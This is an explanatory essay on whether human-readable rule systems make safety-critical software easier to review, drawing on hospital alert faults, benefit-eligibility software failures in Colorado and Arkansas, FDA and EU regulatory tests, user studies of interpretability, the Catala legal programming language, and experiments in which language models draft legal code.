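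The study used GPT-3.5, and today's language models are far more capable, but ChatGPT also lacked information that any reviewer would need. It was given the conditions in words, without the hospital's current drug codes or earlier versions of the rule. It could therefore help with rules that misstated their source, but it could not have found the amiodarone fault. A model with access to the drug list and edit history could look for such faults, but the study did not test that.

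Language models can also help hospitals use the comments that clinicians write when they dismiss alerts. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues used a language model to summarise these comments. Such comments had exposed five of the 68 malfunctions in the earlier study. In one case, an alert overlooked some earlier doses of insulin, and clinicians kept writing that the patient had already received it.

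### Colorado: more than 900 incorrect rules

Benefit offices apply rules that legislators and officials have already written. This should make review easier than in medicine, because a reviewer can compare each rule in the software with the law. In September 2004 Colorado introduced a system to determine who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. It kept the rules separate from the engine, as MYCIN had. The contractor EDS built the engine, and state programmers entered the rules in decision tables.

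Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), reports that by April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Citron, a law professor, cites the notes that accompanied updates to the decision tables. They include these examples:

| What the system did | What the law said |
|---|---|
| Denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer whose income or assets were above certain limits | Neither federal nor state law authorised those limits |
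| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility" | Federal rules did not allow this |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | State law did not disqualify people for a drug conviction unless the court had found that they misused food stamps |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked less than 20 hours a week | Federal law required them to work 20 hours |

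A benefits lawyer who read these rules beside the law could have identified each error. A programmer who knew only the software could not, because the engine was applying the rules as written. A 2005 review by the consulting firm Deloitte partly blamed programmers' misinterpretation of policy. Citron adds that programmers may be tempted to simplify. Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, for example, but it had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. (Some governments have since had lawyers and programmers write such rules together.)

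According to Citron, EDS did not test whether the rules matched the policy, and the state tried the system in a few counties for only 20 days before introducing it everywhere. About 2.9 per cent of food stamp decisions had errors before the new system, compared with 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. These figures include errors of every kind, so they don't show how much harm the incorrect rules did.

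The errors came to light because so many people received wrong decisions. Lawsuits and the scale of the failure then forced officials to search for the faulty rules, but corrections could still take years. A newspaper reported in May 2005 that the system was wrongly denying Medicaid to a cancer survivor, and programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right results, which left false facts in the record for anyone who later reviewed the case. Officials also published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults.

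The system also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Applicants could not easily tell whether the office had the wrong income for them or the software had misapplied the law, so they did not know what to challenge. A programmer could not retrace the decision for them with a command like MYCIN's HOW.

Caseworkers reviewed the system's decisions before making them final, but this did not prevent the errors. Citron attributes the failure largely to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it. The thousands of pages of workarounds suggest automation bias was only part of the explanation. Staff knew about many of the faults but could not correct the rules themselves.

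Citron describes similar problems in other states. In Texas, an audit found that the benefits system gave the wrong answer in four of six food stamp test cases. A lawsuit alleged that California's system had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not completed an annual review that the law did not require. In Florida, the online application form had no option for relatives to apply on a child's behalf, though state law allowed it. A lawyer who checked only the eligibility rules would have missed this fault, because it was in the form.

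Benefit rules, like hospital codes, can become outdated. Colorado's programmers entered cost-of-living adjustments late, so rules that had been correct began to give wrong results. A lawyer's approval is therefore valid only until the law or the amounts change. Somebody has to track those changes and know which rules each one affects.

### Arkansas: errors that came out in court

On 1 January 2016, Arkansas changed how it set the hours of home care for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid. Nurses had previously used their own judgment, which had been the standard for decades according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. Under the new system, an assessor recorded answers about each person's condition, and an algorithm used them to set the hours.

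Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47 per cent of participants had their hours cut. One was Ethel Jacobs, a bed-bound 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, whose care fell from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid represented her and other recipients against the state. Officials said the new assessment was more objective and that many people had gained hours. Recipients argued that the state could not produce data showing the overall effect.

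Legal Aid of Arkansas announced the first suit in May 2016, four months after the change, in *Legal Aid files lawsuit against DHS* (2016). The litigation exposed errors that recipients could not have found on their own. The journalist Colin Lecher reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems with diabetes. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly reduced people's hours. Citron and Ryan Calo, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), cite testimony that Brant Fries, who developed the algorithm, gave in federal court in October 2016.

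A nurse who read a plain list of the conditions that affected the hours might have noticed that diabetes was missing. The cerebral palsy error would have been harder to spot by reading, because the condition did appear in the algorithm. A programmer could have found it by comparing the code with the original design, or by working out the correct hours for a patient with cerebral palsy and checking the algorithm's result against them.

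Assessors' answers also caused errors. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. This resembles the difficulty with MYCIN's question about an "adequate" dose. Checking the algorithm could not have revealed the assessor's error, but someone who knew the patient and saw the recorded answers could have noticed it.

The court rulings concerned how the state had introduced the algorithm, not whether its rules were correct. In 2016 a federal judge found that Arkansas had not adequately explained the changes to the people affected. In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm, which covered about 8,000 people, because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018). The judge allowed the state to use it again after announcing rules for it under state law. Three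 home-care recipients later filed another suit, alleging that officials had violated their right to due process. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that the state settled for $460,000 and agreed to improve the programme for all roughly 11,000 participants.

People wrote the rules in both Colorado and Arkansas, so lawyers and experts could eventually compare them with their sources. This may not be possible for the AI systems some agencies now use. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) describes a state agency that claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. A benefits lawyer can check such a system's decisions on individual cases, but can't compare its rules with the law unless the system can write out the rules it actually applies.

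## 1993 to 2026: the safety argument for readable rules and the experiments that test it

Some researchers favor building safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people, from readable rules, partly because reviewers can compare the rules with their sources.

The dosing rules illustrate their argument. A tester who runs the rules on 1,000 patients learns what the engine recommends for those 1,000. A programmer who reads the rules can also conclude that the engine will recommend the half dose for any patient, tested or not, whose record shows a clearance below 30 and a drug that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. A kidney specialist can read the same rules and object to the threshold.

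### Testing, inspection and proof

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, set out the argument in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He presented it as a "common view" because he found it difficult to identify a consensus. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing gives some confidence in a system, but nobody can feasibly show that it works for every combination of inputs.
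2. If people can read how the system works, domain experts can also inspect it, and programmers can sometimes prove that it meets its specification.
3. Logic-based systems are usually easier to read than systems that learn statistical patterns from data, although the learned systems are more widely used and often more capable.
4. In safety-critical work a wrong decision may be impossible to undo, so developers should put reliability ahead of capability.

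John Fox, a British researcher on medical decision software, noted in *Safe expert systems* (1990) that programs were entering medicine and industrial process control, where people may need an urgent decision based on incomplete information. In a 1993 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Fox wrote that older branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because strong design theories let designers predict, before building a system, how it would fail. He hoped that precise specification languages and verification would bring the same benefit to AI.

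Fox also acknowledged the limits of formal proof. A proof covers only the conditions of use that the specifier anticipated, and Fox thought it unrealistic to expect designers to foresee them all. Corrupted data, users' mistakes and incompatible software versions can also make a system fail even when its design has been proved correct. The hospital alert that stopped when a drug's code changed is an example, since a proof about the old code would still have been valid. Formal methods are also expensive. Muehlhauser cites an industrial project in which engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

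The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a narrower claim, about finding out why a system made a past decision. They imagined a bank using software to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant who sues for racial discrimination. If the software is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to discover why it rejected anyone. If it uses a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of questions, an auditor may be able to see that it relies on where they used to live. The auditor can't ask an author why a question was included, because an algorithm learns the tree from past data. The auditor would still have to judge whether the bank could justify using applicants' past addresses.

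Some evidence suggests that formal proof can catch errors that readers miss. *Knowledge engineering in the communication of information for safety critical systems* (Gurr, 1997) describes a small control system with two stores that received data independently and a "voter" that read both on request. Its designers translated the English specification into a formal model and explored it with an automated tool. The tool found a sequence of actions that did not trigger a safety trip, although the designers had expected it to. They had assumed that once a vote began, nothing else could happen until it finished. Nobody had recorded this assumption, and peer review had not identified it.

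The formal model had faults of its own. It never produced the data that the voter was supposed to return, which became obvious when Gurr drew a diagram of its inputs and outputs. In a second diagram, an unlabelled arrow revealed that the voter could continue after a warning that should have stopped it. The designers needed the proof tool to find one mistake and better diagrams to find the others. This is a single case, and it involved a control system's specification rather than an expert's rules.

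Muehlhauser raised three doubts about the common view. The first concerned scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a belief network with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether the same would hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the network for its belief about any fact, which a rule base does not necessarily allow. XCON's maintainers struggled with about 6,200 readable rules, which suggests that he was right to worry.

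He also doubted that labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict how transparent a system is, and wondered how much that depends on the user interface. ONCOCIN's tables suggest that the interface matters a lot, since they exposed gaps that were hard to see in a list of the same rules.

### The American test: whether a professional can review the basis

Readability has a practical benefit under American law. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee it. The FDA's page for *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the agency's current guidance on which software is excluded, and *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the text. The FDA issued the guidance, which is not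 legally binding, on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month.

To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory test equipment or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, as opposed to a patient.
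4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language the software's purpose, intended patients, and required inputs, and how it produces its recommendations. They should also describe the evidence behind the method. When the software gives advice, it should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected.

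A developer who wanted to sell the dosing rules would therefore identify the guideline behind the threshold, with its date or version. The screen would show the patient's clearance of 22 beside the limit of 30. It would also warn the physician if nobody had measured the clearance, whereas MYCIN ignored rules with unknown conditions without warning. A specialist could use this information to question the advice for a particular patient, but not to find a missing rule.

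Readable rules help only if the professional has time to review them. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. Two of its examples concern digoxin, a form of the digitalis that Swartout's program helped physicians prescribe. Software that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes digoxin can qualify for the exemption. Software that assesses the risk of poisoning from the digoxin level in a patient's blood and indicates treatment with an antidote remains a device. Either program could consist of a few simple rules, but the second guides treatment in an emergency.

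The FDA links urgency to automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared. The agency discussed urgency under the third condition in its 2022 guidance and has since moved it to the fourth. The law firm Covington writes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the move has not changed the overall approach and that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

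The exemption can also cover software that isn't rule-based, such as a program that ranks cancer drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies, if it identifies the studies and explains the ranking. The FDA gives an example that does not qualify, an algorithm that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but did not adequately disclose what information it uses or which variables influenced a recommendation. A physician who reads about an algorithm's training data and test results can judge whether it suits their patients, but a programmer with an inference trace can do more, because they can redo every step.

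Congress and the FDA let the clinician's review replace some of the regulator's. To be exempt, software must enable a professional to do this review, but the exemption does not depend on evidence that professionals actually catch mistakes. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases.

### The European test: whether the software infers

The European Union's AI Act excludes some human-written rules for a different reason. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system. The definition mainly requires that the system "infers" from its inputs how to generate its outputs. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

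The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets that passage narrowly, so an expert system can count as AI even if people wrote all its rules. Software falls outside the definition if it only carries out fixed instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. One example is a database search for customers who bought a certain product last month. The document counts logic-based inference as an AI technique and lists expert systems, inference engines and the chaining of rules among the methods. It describes early medical expert systems, which drew conclusions from patients' symptoms using knowledge that experts had encoded, as a prominent example of AI.

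On this reading, MYCIN would be an AI system. The dosing rules probably would be too, if an inference engine chained them together. But a programmer could also write them as a spreadsheet formula that halves the dose when the clearance is below 30 and the drug leaves through the kidneys. The formula looks more like the Commission's fixed instructions, even though each patient would get the same dose from either version.

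The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It counts some medical expert systems as AI, but elsewhere in the document it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that use predefined rules, without explaining how the two groups differ. It also excludes a traditional chess program that evaluates positions with rules. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the February 2025 draft, says the guidelines "replicated and magnified" the Act's contradictions about human-defined rules. Conventus Law's *EU* objects to the suggestion that expert systems are autonomous, because some are just deterministic tools.

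The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. Meeting the definition does not by itself impose duties, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A developer still can't assume that software is exempt because people wrote its rules, and whether anyone can understand those rules does not affect whether the software meets the definition.

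### Experiments on following rules

For a long time, researchers who built readable models seldom checked whether people could use them. *On Cognitive Preferences* (2018) attributes this partly to a habit of treating any decision tree or set of rules as understandable by definition.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues presented models for predicting credit risk as decision tables, decision trees and written rules, and measured how accurately, quickly and confidently people answered questions with each. The tables did best on all three measures, and users also preferred them. Software learns this kind of model from past cases, but the result fits what ONCOCIN's oncologists and knowledge engineers said about their tables of hand-written rules.

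*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined what makes a set of rules hard to follow. The researchers recruited 900 people online and divided them among six experiments. They invented aliens with unfamiliar food tastes or illnesses to keep participants from using what they already knew. They told participants that a machine learning system had worked out the rules, but had written them by hand to imitate learned ones.

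In three tasks, participants predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and worked out whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of items listed in each rule's conclusion, how often conditions recurred, and how many intermediate concepts the rules used. The table gives their estimates of how each change affected the time to a correct answer.

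| Change to the rules | Seconds added, medicines | Seconds added, recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts written out within the rules instead of defined separately under a name | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

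New concepts slowed people down much more than extra rules did. "Kidney function is severely reduced" and "the drug will build up" are both concepts of this kind. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that people could follow the dosing rules faster if somebody merged them into one: if the clearance is below 30 and the drug leaves mainly through the kidneys, give half the standard dose. But the merged rule would give a reviewer less to criticise, because it would leave out the drug's build-up, the step a specialist would dispute for a patient on dialysis.

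None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, possibly because the researchers had asked participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants were slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of changing one fact than when they had to predict a recommendation. Reviewers face the harder kind of question when they check a threshold, for example whether a patient with a clearance of 31 would get a different dose. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) proposes a software framework to answer such questions for them. It shows knowledge engineers and users why a rule base reached one conclusion instead of another, and what would have changed it, to help them find inconsistent or missing rules.

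The participants were also a favourable sample. Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions, many by rushing through them for the payment. The largest sets had ten rules, far fewer than a working rule base. The rules were about what fictional aliens should eat, so participants could check only whether a recommendation followed from the rules, as a programmer would. The experiment did not test how well a domain expert can judge whether a rule is true.

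### Experiments on noticing mistakes

The safety argument depends on people noticing when a system is wrong, which is a different skill from following its steps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a formula that adds up a fixed amount for each feature. The researchers fitted the formula to real sales, so it was a learned model rather than a set of hand-written rules, but it was easy to read. For instance, one line added $350,000 for each bathroom.

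In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants could see the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions predicted the same price for all but one of them. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

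As expected, people who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. The researchers saved an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms for last. The formula overvalued it because it ignored how unusual that combination was. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003), even though they had the $350,000 in front of them. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups moved about equally far from the model's price.

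The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York's prices had confused participants. The results were similar. The other two experiments suggest an explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. They suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment itself.

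These remedies have precedents in expert systems. The judges in MYCIN's blinded evaluation each recommended a treatment before they rated anyone else's, and Compton's software warned experts when a patient fell outside the range of earlier cases. The FDA now advises developers to avoid overloading clinicians with information. But a specialist who reviews a rule base usually reads the rule first, which may anchor their judgment the way the formula did.

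Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public, who may know little about apartment prices, so a specialist might do better. Their formula also used all its features every time, whereas an inference trace shows only the rules that mattered in one case. Even so, their results give reason not to assume that a clear display helps people find errors. Similarly, in medicine, a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues, as summarised by Lage and colleagues, found that very detailed explanations from clinical decision-support software increased users' trust but also led them to rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but lowered trust.

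*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested what happens when an explanation is partly wrong. Participants tried to learn how an AI system classified graphs of data over time. The real rule depended on peaks or troughs in certain places, and the researchers varied how correct the explanations were. Fourteen people could state the rule after seeing fully correct explanations, compared with 17 when the explanations were 85 per cent correct, four at 70 per cent and two at 55 per cent. Small errors may therefore do little harm, while larger ones make an explanation almost useless for discovering the rule. The scoring was generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer.

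MYCIN's builders avoided this problem by generating the English explanation from the same code that the engine ran. A separate explanation of a learned system isn't guaranteed to match what the system does, so a reviewer may approve a sensible explanation when the system is doing something else.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) let people correct a learned model as well as read its explanations. The model identified concepts that people could understand, then used them to make its prediction, and participants could change a concept they thought was wrong. Members of the public played 1,456 games of blackjack with the model's suggestions. About 65 per cent of their changes were to an inaccurate version of the model and 35 per cent to an accurate one, which suggests that they noticed some of the inaccurate version's faults. But many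 changes, by experts as well as the public, were made to see how the model would react, and the researchers found signs that it was not sensitive to the changed concepts. In a rule base, a programmer can look up which rules use a fact and see whether correcting it should alter the conclusion.

People can also read a rule correctly and still judge it badly. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a study in which participants could write their own rules or adopt a set that an AI system had learned from data. The learned rules were more accurate, but most participants preferred rules that reflected their own logic and knowledge of the subject. One participant changed thresholds and added features step by step, and another abandoned her rules after four rounds to try a different set. The preference is a problem for the safety argument because it suggests that reviewers may approve a rule because it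 matches what they already believe. But the participants may have had good reason to distrust a learned rule that made no sense to them, since a pattern in one set of data may not hold elsewhere.

SAIC's experiment was closer to a real review than any of these studies. SAIC planted faults in nuclear power systems, and people found more of them with a checking tool than by reading alone. Together with the apartment experiments, this suggests that readable rules are most useful to reviewers who have a specific task and a tool that directs their attention.

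### Whether readable rules perform worse

Even if people could review rules perfectly, a hospital might still prefer an unreadable system that gave much better advice. Nusser, whose 2009 work Muehlhauser relies on, wrote that methods with high predictive performance are usually hard to interpret, while rules, decision trees and linear models usually predict less well. The European Commission similarly says that driverless cars have to deal with far more situations than a system of predefined rules can handle. Participants in *Editable XAI* faced the same choice on a small scale and preferred their own rules to more accurate ones.

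Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data come in a table with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. For example, three short rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted re-arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose workings are secret. Rudin added that people who understand a model can spot and correct problems in the data, which may make the next version more accurate.

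Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite six works as evidence that simple, transparent models can match complex ones, and their own two-feature formula was almost as accurate as their eight-feature version. However, algorithms learned Rudin's rules from data, so Rudin's reply is a good defence of readable models but a weaker defence of rules that experts write from their own knowledge. A specialist can check whether a learned rule is plausible, but it has no human author who can explain which cases prompted it.

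The reply is also weaker when the information does not fit into a table. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of such a task that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

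MYCIN had also compared well with specialists, but only on a few kinds of infection. Microsoft compared its system with physicians, not a rule base, so the result does not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by requiring hand-written rules. But the system's lead is so large that anyone who required such rules for open-ended diagnosis would have to show that they were nearly as accurate. Otherwise, the rules could harm patients through wrong diagnoses that a less readable system would have avoided.

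The objection is much weaker for public benefits. In Colorado the right decision was the one the law required, and the law was already a set of written rules. A learned system could at best have matched a correct rule base, and a benefits lawyer would have found it harder to check.

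## 2020 to 2026: rules written by mixed teams and by language models

Colorado's programmers entered more than 900 incorrect benefit rules, partly because they misread the law. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that lets a lawyer work beside the programmer while the rules are being written. The language is for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes, pensions and family benefits.

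Merigoux and his colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration. Officially, the lawyers wrote a detailed specification in ordinary French and the programmers turned it into code, often without looking at the law itself. In practice, the specification was often ambiguous, and the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers then checked the software by writing test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

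In Catala, each piece of code sits directly below the paragraph of law it implements. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer explains the paragraph and looks for situations the code would get wrong. Merigoux and colleagues don't expect lawyers to write Catala alone.

### A tax rule with an exception

Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The limit is $500,000 for some married couples who file jointly. A slightly simplified version of their code follows. The lines beginning with # stand in for the text of the law, which the real file includes in full.

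```
# Paragraph (b)(1): the limit is $250,000.
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

# Paragraph (b)(2)(A): for certain joint returns, it is $500,000.
exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Under a separate rule, paragraph (A) applies only if either spouse has owned the home for long enough, both have lived there for long enough, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years. A couple who meet these conditions and make a profit of $400,000 pay no tax on it. If only one of them had lived in the house, the limit would be $250,000 and they would owe tax on the remaining $150,000.

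The word "exception" determines which definition the program uses when both apply. In R1, the priority depended on how many facts each rule matched, and in DMS1 it depended on the order of the rules in the file, so a reader could easily overlook it. A Catala program also stops if two definitions apply and neither has priority. If the programmer forgets the word "exception", the program still works for a single taxpayer, because only the first definition applies. For a couple who qualify for the higher limit, it stops with an error, whereas ONCOCIN's engine would have used whichever rule it tried first. The programmer still needs a test case with such a couple to find the mistake before the program is used.

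To write the code, the team also has to settle details that the paragraph leaves open. A tax regulation defines a year as 365 days for this purpose, so the code requires 730 days each of ownership and residence. The code records the two periods separately, which makes it clear that they don't have to overlap.

A program translates Catala code into an ordinary programming language so that a computer can run it. Merigoux and colleagues proved the most delicate step of this translation correct, using software that checks proofs. The theorem they first planned to prove turned out to be false, so they needed a different version. The proof covers a simplified form of the language. It gives programmers good reason to trust the translation, but it does not show that the Catala code matches the law.

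### What the French projects found

Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to write out the rules for French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. Their version has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared its results with those of the state's online simulator and found no differences. But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its published source code. The code left out an exception for France's overseas territories, where the income limit does not apply to families with one child. The researchers' test cases had missed this error, and they noticed it while reading the code soon after working through the law line by line. The simulator's developers corrected it.

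French income tax was a harder case. The tax authority's program dated from 1990 and had 80,000 lines in a language that nobody else used, plus 6,000 lines of handwritten C. The rules for a single article of law could be scattered through the program, and only a handful of experts could read it. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko worked out precisely what the old language meant and built new software to run it, without the handwritten C. They did not rewrite the tax law in Catala. The new software passed the authority's private test cases, and the authority began moving to it. Passing those tests shows that the software gives the results the authority expected, but not that the rules match the tax code, which *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) puts at about 3,500 pages.

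Researchers studying housing benefits could not see the official program, so they wrote their own version and met the officials who draft the law. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reports that developers translating the law into code make many small choices that nobody notices, and groups these choices under imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The researchers also found that errors in published legal texts are normal and that nobody in the administration had an overview of this area of law. A lawyer could therefore confirm that the code matches the text and still approve a mistake in the text itself.

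Merigoux (2022) reports that the housing project team wrote 7,000 lines of code for 106 pages of law. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. That comes to 170 hours, or about 1.6 hours per page of law.

### Eighteen law students and a planted error

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether people trained in law could read Catala. They recruited 18 law graduates on a master's course in Paris, none of whom had ever programmed. The students heard a short introduction to the project and to the first paragraph of Section 121, then spent 10 minutes reading the code and 15 minutes questioning the people who wrote it. The researchers had planted an error by replacing a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to".

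After the discussion, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour crash course, though they acknowledge that the study lacked scientific rigour. But five of the seven had not spotted the error, and were willing to vouch for code with a reversed comparison. The students were French and did not know American tax law, so a tax lawyer might do better. The researchers believe that familiarity with the law and some basic training would make lawyers confident enough to certify code, but they did not test whether that confidence would be justified.

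### How a language model drafts a rule

A language model could write the first draft of a rule much faster than a lawyer and a programmer working together. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested this on 591 provisions of French law that people had already translated into Catala. The provisions covered housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. The process had six steps:

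1. **Source text.** The model receives one provision in French, such as a paragraph that sets the amount of a housing benefit.
2. **Vocabulary.** It also receives Catala declarations, written by people, that name the facts and amounts the rule can use.
3. **Examples.** The researchers either show the model up to 16 similar provisions with their translations or train it further on 416 of them.
4. **Draft.** The model writes the rule in Catala.
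5. **Syntax check.** A program checks whether the draft follows Catala's grammar.
6. **Comparison.** Other programs measure how closely the draft resembles the human translation.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala for 2.2 per cent of the 89 test provisions when given no examples, 46.1 per cent with one example and 88.8 per cent with 16. The best specially trained model reached 93.3 per cent.

Valid code can still be wrong. Drafts from one of the two models that reached 93.3 per cent needed an average of about 40 edits per 100 elements of code to match the human version. Lorenzo and colleagues examined four drafts more closely and found that some of those edits would not have changed the result.

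| Draft | What the model got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | The whole rule, with "up to 30 April" in place of "before 1 May" | Nothing, although the comparison counted the date as a difference |
| B | The amount, €8.70 | The dates between which the amount applied |
| C | The start date, and an extra €323 for each additional dependant | The end date, which it invented |
| D | Part of the condition | It left out an exception, added a date that was not in the text, and broke Catala's grammar |

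The syntax check caught draft D, but it would have accepted a rule that omitted the same exception but had valid syntax. An invented end date could make a benefit rule stop applying without warning, much as the amiodarone alert stopped for new patients when a drug code changed.

A lawyer needs to see where each date in a draft came from, because comparing the draft with its source paragraph isn't always enough to correct the dates. The human translators also included dates that were not in the paragraph, because they knew from elsewhere when each amount was in force. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in this experiment, but they would also need that information.

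Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the drafts on test cases, because the available tests covered whole programs and the models wrote one provision at a time. They also did not ask lawyers to approve or reject the drafts. A benefit office would need both steps. The researchers measured how closely the drafts resembled human code, so they have no error rate for benefit payments calculated from the drafts. They also mixed the provisions before dividing them into training and test sets, so the models might do worse on an unfamiliar area of law. They suggest that a lawyer and a programmer could start from the drafts, but don't claim that anyone can use them as they are.

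Georgetown University's Beeck Center has tried similar methods on American benefits. In summer 2024 it ran a challenge in which 12 teams explored whether generative AI could help turn benefits policy into code (Beeck Center, 2025). Its *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, documents four experiments with the rules for food stamps and Medicaid, two of the programmes that Colorado's software had got wrong. The researchers asked chatbots about the policies, had models summarise them in a form that software could read, and tried to improve the resulting code through extra training or by supplying relevant policy text. They considered the field still at an early stage.

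### What the reviewer reads

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses logic to check a language model's output against a policy. According to *VERAFI* (2025), this approach uses a language model to turn a policy written in ordinary language into structured rules. Each rule has a formal expression for the computer and a plain-language version. For the dosing example, the two might look like this:

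| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Formal | `(=> (and (< clearance 30) leaves_by_kidneys) (= dose_percent 50))` |
| Plain language | If the clearance is below 30 and the drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, give 50 per cent of the standard dose |

A solver can check the formal rules for conflicts, but a physician would probably read only the plain-language version. If the formal version had "<=" where it should have "<", the physician could approve a correct sentence while the system ran a slightly different rule. A language model, unlike MYCIN's templates, can write two versions that differ, so somebody has to check that they agree.

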